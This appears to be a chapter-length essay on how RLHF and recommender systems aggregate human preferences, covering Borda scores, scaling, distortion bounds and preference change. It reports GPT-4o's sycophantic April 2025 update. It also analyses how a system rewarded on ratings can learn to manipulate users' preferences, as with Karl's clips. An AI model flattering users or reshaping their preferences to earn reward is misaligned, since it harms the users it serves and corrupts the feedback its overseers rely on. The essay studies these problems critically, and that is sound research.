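Suppose a chatbot can give a brief, full or rambling answer. Sixty percent of people rank these from best to worst in that order. The other 40% would rather have too much information than too little, so they rank the full answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last. Everyone chooses consistently, and each pair of answers comes up equally often.

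| Comparison | People who choose the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or full | 60% | 42% |
| Brief or rambling | 60% | 78% |
| Full or rambling | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can reproduce the real percentages. The best-fitting scores give the wrong percentage for every pair of answers, though they match each answer's average. In both columns, the full answer wins 70% of its comparisons on average, the brief one 60% and the rambling one 20%. The full answer therefore gets the highest score, though most people prefer the brief one.

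An answer's Borda score is its average win rate, and Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, a small change to one answer's fitted score can't improve the predictions, which is true only when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Since a higher fitted score always means a higher predicted average, the two orders must match. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the theorem for RLHF.

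The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. A real reward model has to score answers nobody has compared, so its scores depend on each other, and it can even give the lower of two scores to the answer everyone prefers.

Choosing the full answer is defensible, because nobody ranks it last. Critics object that the Borda count favours bland options in this way. It also makes the result depend on which answers the developer includes. Without the rambling answer, the brief one would win by 60% to 40%, much as the rubbish tip changed the best use of the town's plot. Near-copies of an answer can also shift the scores, and language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

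Step 4 can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the example, the full answer's score is about 0.3 higher than the brief one's. If the original model gave both equally often, light optimisation might make the full answer 1.4 times as common as the brief one, and optimisation ten times as strong would make it 21 times as common.

### The comparison hidden in *β*

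Borda scores depend only on how often people choose each answer, but a developer may want to know which answer is better for people on average. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B 0.5 to 60% of users, while A is worth 0 and B 1 to the other 40%. B has the higher average utility:

- A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36
- B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

If *β* is 5 for everyone, A wins about 38% of comparisons and the reward model correctly ranks B first. If *β* is 50, the first group almost always picks A despite caring so little, so A wins about 60% of comparisons and the reward model ranks A first.

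Now shrink the second group's utilities to a tenth of their size and multiply its *β* by ten.

| *β*, first group | *β*, second group | Second group's utilities (A, B) | A's win rate | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0, 1 | 38% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 50 | 0, 0.1 | 38% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 50 | 0, 1 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 500 | 0, 0.1 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.34 |

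The first two rows describe the same choices by every person, and so do the last two. Yet B is better on average in one row of each pair and A in the other. The formula contains only the product of *β* and the difference in utility, so we can't tell a strong preference with a low *β* from a weak preference with a high one. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about a model that learns how much weight a person gives to different qualities of an answer. Separating the weights from *β* requires a rule, in this case that the weights add up to 1.

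Assuming a common *β* is therefore an interpersonal comparison. It means treating two people as having the same amount at stake if they choose between two answers with the same consistency. This is like counting noticeable steps in temperature, which favoured Ines because she could notice smaller differences.

The assumption would be reasonable if people chose inconsistently only when they cared little, but there are other causes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses the same parameter to represent how committed annotators are to their work, so a bored annotator has a low *β* however much the answers matter. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that people may also choose inconsistently because two options are hard to compare, even if one is much better. Annotators may also be inattentive at times and sometimes favour an answer by default.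 *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any rewards can then fit the comparisons, given suitable assumptions about attention and defaults, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

A developer can at least choose the scale openly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates the weights that each person would give to different facts about patients, and rescales everyone's list of weights to the same length (the square root of the sum of the squares) before averaging. Making each list add up to 1 instead can change the result. Suppose Ines cares only about the years of life a transplant would add, while Karl gives these years a weight of 0.6 and time on the waiting list a weight of 0.8. In the average, added years count twice as much as waiting time if the lists have equal lengths, and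 two and a half times as much if they have equal sums.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Even if everyone has the same *β*, RLHF can choose badly. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users slightly prefer one answer and 30% strongly prefer another. Suppose *β* is 1, and the majority's answer is 1 unit better for the majority but 10 units worse for the minority. The majority's answer wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. It would still win 51% if it were 10 million units worse for the minority, because the minority already picks its preferred answer almost every time, so its choices can't show that it cares more.

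Aouad and colleagues propose a different way to fit the scores, which counts only which option won each pair and ignores the margin. This recovers the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with personas modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. It doesn't help in the 70/30 example, where the spread is lopsided, as it tends to be when a minority has a lot at stake.

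Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can get. They call a rule for how often a model gives each answer a policy, and define a training method's distortion as the largest possible value, over all populations of users, of

highest average utility of any policy / average utility of the policy the method produces

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the welfare they could have had. When *β* is 50 for everyone in the earlier example, RLHF picks A, and the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

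No method can avoid distortion altogether. Suppose *β* is 5, and 10% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the rest get 0.044 from B and nothing from A. Each answer wins half the comparisons, because the minority almost always choose A and the majority choose B only slightly more often than A. A's average utility is 0.10 and B's is 0.04. If we swapped the names, the data would look the same but B would be the better answer, so the data can't show which answer is better. When only one of many answers is valuable, a method that uses one comparison from each person can do little better than guess.

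Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't need a reward model. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the first example, this policy would give the brief answer, which a majority prefers to each of the others. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each of the three answers some of the time.

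| Method | Distortion when any policy is allowed | Distortion when the policy must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about *β* and about *β*²/4 | Can grow exponentially with *β*, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About *β*/2 | At most about *β*/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |

These approximations hold for large *β*. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, *β* is about 4.6, and Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34. RLHF does much worse in the second column because the reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best. If most comparisons involve an answer that the AI can hardly ever give, the reward model can rank the other answers in the wrong order.

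This is a strong argument for Nash learning if we accept two assumptions about utility. The first is that everyone has the same *β*. The second is that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is weaker than normalising each person's scale to run from 0 to 1, because utilities of 0 and 0.1 also satisfy it. Only the common *β* therefore rules out the second reading of our example. The ratio also needs a meaningful zero. If the true zero were one unit lower, the loss from choosing A would be the same, but the ratio would be 1.70/1.36, or 1.25.

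### Choosing a policy by its effects on people

Developers could instead record who made each choice, estimate each person's preferences separately and then decide how to combine them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show that pooling can hide a compromise. Suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to half the population, and 0, 0.5 and 1 to the other half. In the pooled data, every comparison is a tie. Separate records show that B is worth 0.5 to everyone.

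Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to do the combining. A model's internal settings affect people's welfare in complicated ways, so they work instead with the model's "impact", a list of how much more of each feature, such as detail or caution, it delivers than it would by choosing at random. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the items on this list, with weights estimated from that person's own choices. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a routine calculation. They prove that, with the right settings, the model can produce any impact inside the shape and come as close as we like to any impact on its edge.

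Suppose half of a system's decisions are between a detailed and a brief answer, and half are between a cautious and a bold one. Getting the detailed answer instead of the brief one is worth 6 to Ines and −4 to Karl. Getting the cautious answer instead of the bold one is worth −1 to Ines and 2 to Karl. If the system gives the detailed answer with probability *d* and the cautious one with probability *c*, its impact is ½(*d* − ½) and ½(*c* − ½), and their welfare is

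- Ines: 6 × ½(*d* − ½) − 1 × ½(*c* − ½)
- Karl: −4 × ½(*d* − ½) + 2 × ½(*c* − ½)

The table compares four rules. The last column shows what happens to *d* if we double all of Karl's numbers, which would be consistent with his choices if we also halved his *β*.

| Rule | *d* | *c* | Ines | Karl | Total | *d* if Karl's numbers double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0% |
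| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 75% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Best for the worst off | 65% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 68% |
| A random person decides | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried such rules on people's choices about who should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a car should spare in a crash, and which of two chatbot answers is better. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare, using RLHF, and giving everyone an equal chance to decide each left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person protected them but lowered average welfare, mostly because the system had to accommodate a small number of people.

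Letting a random person decide lost 16% of the highest possible total for kidneys, 26% for chatbot answers, 31% for food and 42% for car crashes. The loss was larger where people agreed less. In theory the loss has no upper limit, so these results are fairly reassuring, but they rely on the same estimates of how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply one formula with one noise scale to everyone, and leave the designer to set each person's weight in the total. Someone who chooses more consistently gets larger numbers and so more influence. In the kidney data, people changed their answer to 6.9% of the questions they saw again. They may have cared little, found the question hard or changed their minds, but the formula treats all three as weak preference.

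This method sets each person's zero at what they would get if the system chose at random, so it measures how much they gain from the system, not how well their life is going. The "worst off" person is therefore whoever gains least. A rich user whom the system slightly annoys counts as worse off than a destitute one whom it slightly helps.

### Averages, floors and equal say

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers who want to aggregate people's preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, so it doesn't justify adding the numbers that come from assuming a common *β*. The best argument for averaging is that a minority with a lot at stake should sometimes prevail over a majority that hardly cares. This requires knowing who has a lot at stake, and comparisons of answers are poor evidence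 of that.

More detailed feedback would help with part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist in a population and how common each is. But no number of comparisons can separate *β* from the scale of a person's utilities. Response times may help show how strong a preference is, though people also differ in how fast they read. For a decision like kidney allocation, it would be better to find out directly what each patient stands to lose.

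Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, do not use the scale of people's utilities. They judge how good a policy is for someone by the share of all possible policies that the person ranks below it, which stays the same if we double the person's utilities. They can then apply voting rules or, for example, let any 30% of people veto 30% of the policies. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) has the related aim of making a model reflect groups of people in proportion to their size.

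Giving people an equal say is a fair way to share influence when nobody knows how much is at stake for whom. Letting a random person decide also gives people no reason to lie, whereas under RLHF they can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But in the table, an equal say leaves both Ines and Karl with nothing, when another policy would give each of them 0.20. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that a reward model trained on the choices of unrepresentative contractors doesn't represent society's preferences, and giving those contractors an equal say wouldn't fix that.

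Putting the worst off first requires comparable levels of welfare, which are even harder to get from choices between answers than comparable units. A floor, which requires that nobody be worse off than under some baseline, is easier to defend. We can check this for Karl using only his own preferences, and doubling the numbers that represent them doesn't change the result. The baseline should be better than random choice, because a coin toss between a safe answer and a dangerous one wouldn't protect anyone. A floor also lets one person with unusual preferences prevent improvements for everyone else, so it suits serious harms better than matters of taste such as the length of an answer.

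For those matters, a developer can often avoid the conflict by giving Ines detailed answers and Karl brief ones. That isn't possible when one decision affects them both, for example if a hospital used the system to choose which of them gets a kidney.

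## AI systems that change the preferences they act on

Giving Ines detailed answers and Karl brief ones works as long as their tastes stay the same. But people's preferences change, and a system that answers someone's questions every day, or picks what they read, may be one of the causes. Its developers would then be training it on preferences it had helped to form.

### What the systems act on

AI systems act on several kinds of signal, which are evidence of different things.

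| Signal | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Karl watches a video to the end | Revealed preference |
| Rating | He gives an answer a thumbs-up | Subjective utility, if he means that it pleased him, or a preference for answers like it |
| Instruction | He asks for a shorter answer | What he wants now, which may differ from his considered view |
| Considered judgement | After thinking it over, he says he wants to watch less | Respected preference |

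Developers often use one kind of signal as if it were another. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers usually evaluate recommender systems, the programs that choose posts, videos or products for people, by counting clicks and similar behaviour. They take these to show how satisfied users are.

### Engagement and stated preferences

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want what they engage with. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm favoured tweets that it predicted the user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. The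 users then read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table compares the algorithm's feed with the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, except in the first row, which comes from Twitter's own experiments.

| | Type of measure | Algorithm's feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
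| Time spent on Twitter | Revealed preference | Longer |
| Wanting to see such tweets | Stated preference | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | Stated preference | 0.18 lower |
| Happiness while reading | Subjective utility | 0.12 higher |
| Anger while reading | Subjective utility | 0.27 higher |

These differences are small, but for political tweets the revealed preferences are the opposite of the stated ones. The political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier than the others, and its feed made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

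Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, more happiness and less partisanship, though it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A real platform might do better because it could choose from far more than twenty tweets. Still, a feed that gives readers what they say they want can make them less willing to listen to anyone else.

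Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence. Someone who says they don't want angry political content but reads it every night may be failing to live up to their own judgement, or may just be giving the respectable answer, and their survey answer doesn't show which.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for broad values, such as tradition and caring, among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express the values those people said they held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm favoured tended to express different ones (−0.15). In a replication, the correlation for the algorithm’s posts was negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

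Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain part of the gap. Likes and reposts fitted people's stated values fairly well, but replies fitted them much less, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the researchers recorded only 961 acts of engagement, and about 7% of all engagement was replies. But an angry reply may reveal only a wish to answer back, so much can depend on which behaviour a developer treats as revealing a preference.

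### When users like being flattered

Asking people what they like doesn't always help. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward during training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

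OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But the case shows that users can respond well to a model that its developer soon concludes is bad for them. One reason may be that a rating covers a single answer. Karl might enjoy every compliment and still not want an assistant that compliments everything he does, because he could no longer learn anything from its praise. Adding up his ratings of separate answers would not reveal this preference about the assistant as a whole.

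### Do recommender systems make people better off?

People who build recommender systems often defend them by saying the systems learn what users prefer and find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this is an argument about welfare, because it assumes people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and rely on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

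The defence infers people's welfare from what they do, as with Ines's shopping, but every step of that inference is weaker for a feed than for groceries. Someone who replies to an angry post may not have wanted to see it. What people watch is poor evidence of what they prefer, because the system decides what they can choose from. If it predicts that Karl likes football and shows him little else, he will watch a lot of football, and the prediction will look correct. Even if he does come to prefer football, that is weak evidence that football is good for him, because the system may have shaped the preference.

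Khosrowi and Beck's argument defeats this justification for recommender systems, but it doesn't show that the systems make people worse off. A developer could instead adopt Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are only fallible evidence of what benefits people. They would then have to show that engagement with the content in question is good evidence that it benefits people. Milli and colleagues' results suggest this would be hard for political posts.

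### How a system can gain by changing preferences

A system rewarded for satisfying preferences can earn that reward by finding what people want or by changing what they want to something easier to supply.

Suppose a video service chooses what Karl watches on two evenings, and he rates each evening out of 10. Left alone, he would pick documentaries at random and give them a 5. The service could find better documentaries, which he would give a 6, or show him angry political clips, which he would give a 3. But one evening of clips would change his preferences, so that he would then give clips a 10, the better documentaries a 2 and randomly picked ones a 1.

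| What Karl watches on both evenings | By his preferences at the time | By his initial preferences | By his changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documentaries, if left alone | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Better documentaries | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Clips | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If training rewards the service for the total of Karl's actual ratings, the service will learn to show clips, which earn 3 points fewer than the better documentaries on the first evening but 4 more on the second. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever earns the highest total, and changing Karl's preferences is one way to earn it.

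The best choice depends on which preferences we judge by:

- **His initial preferences:** the better documentaries win, by 12 to 6.
- **The preferences he ends up with:** clips win. They score 20 with the Karl who has watched them, while the documentaries leave his preferences unchanged and score 12.
- **Both sets:** we could require that a plan be at least as good as leaving him alone by both his initial and his changed preferences. The better documentaries pass, by 12 to 10 and 4 to 2, while clips fail because his initial preferences give them only 6. Showing clips on just one evening fails too, with 9.

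Adding up the ratings Karl gives at the time also assumes that a point means the same to him before and after the change. Comparing units between two people raises the same problem. If we halved the ratings he gives after the change, clips would total 8, less than the documentaries. A real service can avoid the question by counting minutes watched, but then a minute Karl watches out of compulsion counts as much as one he enjoys.

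The numbers also don't show that the clips are bad for him. We could replace the clips with piano lessons, which he dislikes at first but comes to love so much that he loses interest in documentaries. The table would be the same, but most people would think the lessons had done him good. The requirement that a change be acceptable under both sets of preferences would rule out the lessons as well as the clips.

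### Eight possible objectives

Earlier researchers had noticed this incentive, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and one reward function scores what happens. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, we need a further value judgement to decide what the system should do.

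They also prove a result for simple cases like Karl's, with one possible change of preferences and no way back. If the average reward in the long run is higher after the change than the system could get without it, the best policy over a long enough period always causes the change. Karl's service meets this condition, because it gets 10 an evening after the change and at most 6 without it.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, several of which resemble current training methods. Developers who train a recommender system to maximise engagement over time evaluate each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. RLHF is closer to using the person's final preferences, because people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced their preferences. A developer who learns someone's preferences once, and then uses them to train a system over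 long simulated conversations, evaluates those conversations by the person's initial preferences.

Using initial preferences isn't necessarily safe, even though the system gains nothing by creating new ones. If the developer first studied Karl after his evening of clips, the system would try to keep him as he was then, and would win him back if he lost interest. The system can even have a reason to push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that judges by this ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him on because he used to want it.

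Another objective is to maximize only the immediate reward. This would protect Karl, because clips score just 3 on the first evening. It would not protect people from clickbait, which gets a click now but makes them trust the service less later. Planning further ahead would discourage clickbait, so neither a short nor a long horizon removes every incentive for bad influence.

A developer could instead require the system to let someone's preferences develop as they would have without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing. The rule would also forbid much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain hopeful because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even though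 they have no theory of how to do it.

### Change or noise?

Some later work has asked how stable people's preferences are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) responded to a call from Carroll's group and others for real data. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a single available kidney. Each description listed eight facts about the patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes.

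Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts changed so that people would be less likely to remember them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

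The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers divided participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much their models changed. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects than for the 147 who were stable in both. In three of four tests, the models also made more errors when their training data was older.

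The changes are much harder to interpret. The people with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should use their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices are better. The people with the least stable answers may have been careless or undecided, or they may have thought about each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't settle this from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

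They argue that the instability isn't just noise, partly because people changed their answers more often on difficult pairs. But noise would produce this pattern too, because under the Bradley-Terry formula people choose less consistently when two options are close in value, even if their preferences never change. The repeated questions within a session may be more informative. Few people change their moral views during one survey, so inconsistent answers there give a rough idea of how much of the instability is noise. The study also covered only days and used hypothetical patients, and lasting changes of view may take much longer.

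To find out whether Karl's video service changed his preferences, we would need to know how they would have developed without it. The best evidence would probably come from similar people whom researchers had randomly assigned not to use it.

### Other targets for AI systems

A natural response is to act on laundered preferences, the ones people would have if they were informed and consistent. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that every such correction relies on a standard from outside the person's preferences, such as a view about which choices to ignore because of addiction. OpenAI needed something like this standard with GPT-4o. Users' ratings favoured the new model, so the company had to make its own judgement, probably a correct one, that flattery was bad for users.

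Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value", which also record why people want things. Two people may both rank their careers above their relationships, one out of ambition and the other because of social pressure. A system with a record of these reasons could try to distinguish a change of mind that someone would endorse from one caused by manipulation. It might also learn that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality than about living as long as possible.

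This would help with some of the problems in Keswani and colleagues' study. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also has the same difficulty as Haybron and Tiberius's personal values, because we can know why Ines and Karl each want a kidney without knowing which of them would gain more from it. And a system that can change people's preferences may be able to change their reasons as well.

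*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes holding AI systems to standards that fit their roles. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and a more specialised system should meet the standards of its task. The people with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. We already hold human professionals to the standards of their roles. For example, a good doctor doesn't frighten patients into wanting more appointments, even if they would be grateful afterwards.

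A role standard can forbid flattery without settling whether flattery lowers a person's welfare. Here it resembles Scanlon's view of urgency, which concerns what people owe each other. Role standards are therefore easier to apply than corrected preferences, but less useful for measuring welfare, since a system could meet every standard for its role and leave its users no better off. Negotiating the standards also requires some way to combine the views of people who disagree, which again raises the problem of how much each person counts.

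Such a standard could include limits on influence. Forbidding all influence is too strict, and Carroll and colleagues stress how hard it is to say which kinds are legitimate. Forbidding particular methods, such as deception, is easier than judging every change in what people want. Role standards with a few such limits seem the most practical option for now, because a developer can apply them without deciding which of Karl's preferences are genuine. They would still not cover the slow influence of a feed that only picks what to show next and never deceives anyone.

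### The case for doing what users ask

A simpler policy is to do what users ask. They usually know more about their own lives than the system does, and they can correct it when it misunderstands them. An instruction is also better evidence of what someone wants than a click, because they have put the wish into words. The anti-paternalist argument for deferring to people's choices is especially strong here, because a company that trained its assistant on its own idea of a good life would impose that idea on millions of people, and might choose one that was good for business.

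But users can ask for incompatible things. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to be healthier and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. When only one meal is at stake, the assistant could remind her of what she said and then place the order. If she had asked it to keep her off gambling sites, there would be a stronger case for holding her to the earlier request, at least for a while.

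The case for deferring to a request is also weaker when the assistant helped to produce it. In another version of the story, Alice's assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well. Eventually she stops worrying and is happy with her diet. If the assistant then respects her wishes, it is partly deferring to preferences that it shaped.

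### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and neither company asks for simple obedience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. In an earlier summary of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that users and developers can customise a model's behaviour within the company's rules. It also wrote that models should help users "make their own best decisions" by trying to understand their goals and giving critical feedback, without steering them with an agenda.

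The Spec explicitly discourages flattery, but OpenAI had no test for it when the company released the April 2025 update. OpenAI has since promised to add one. A published standard can affect a model's behaviour only if training and testing enforce it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models. A model should consider what the user is asking for, the goals behind the request, and the user's right to make decisions about their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks is wrong, the model should explain its concerns and then fix the bug the user's way. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

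The constitution draws on several ideas of welfare. It says users should leave a conversation feeling better off, which is close to subjective utility. It also appeals to humanity's accumulated wisdom about what is good for people, including the view that flattery and isolation are harmful, which is closer to an objective standard. For reliance on the model, it uses something like respected preferences, where reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who just wants working code may not mind never learning to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills probably would.

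That test works well for code, where users can easily imagine doing without the help. It is harder to apply to someone who has confided in a chatbot for years, because they would be reflecting with preferences the chatbot had helped to form. We could also ask whether they would have approved of the change before it began, as we did with Karl. But this stricter test would also count against good influences, such as a therapist who helped someone in a way they had never thought they wanted.
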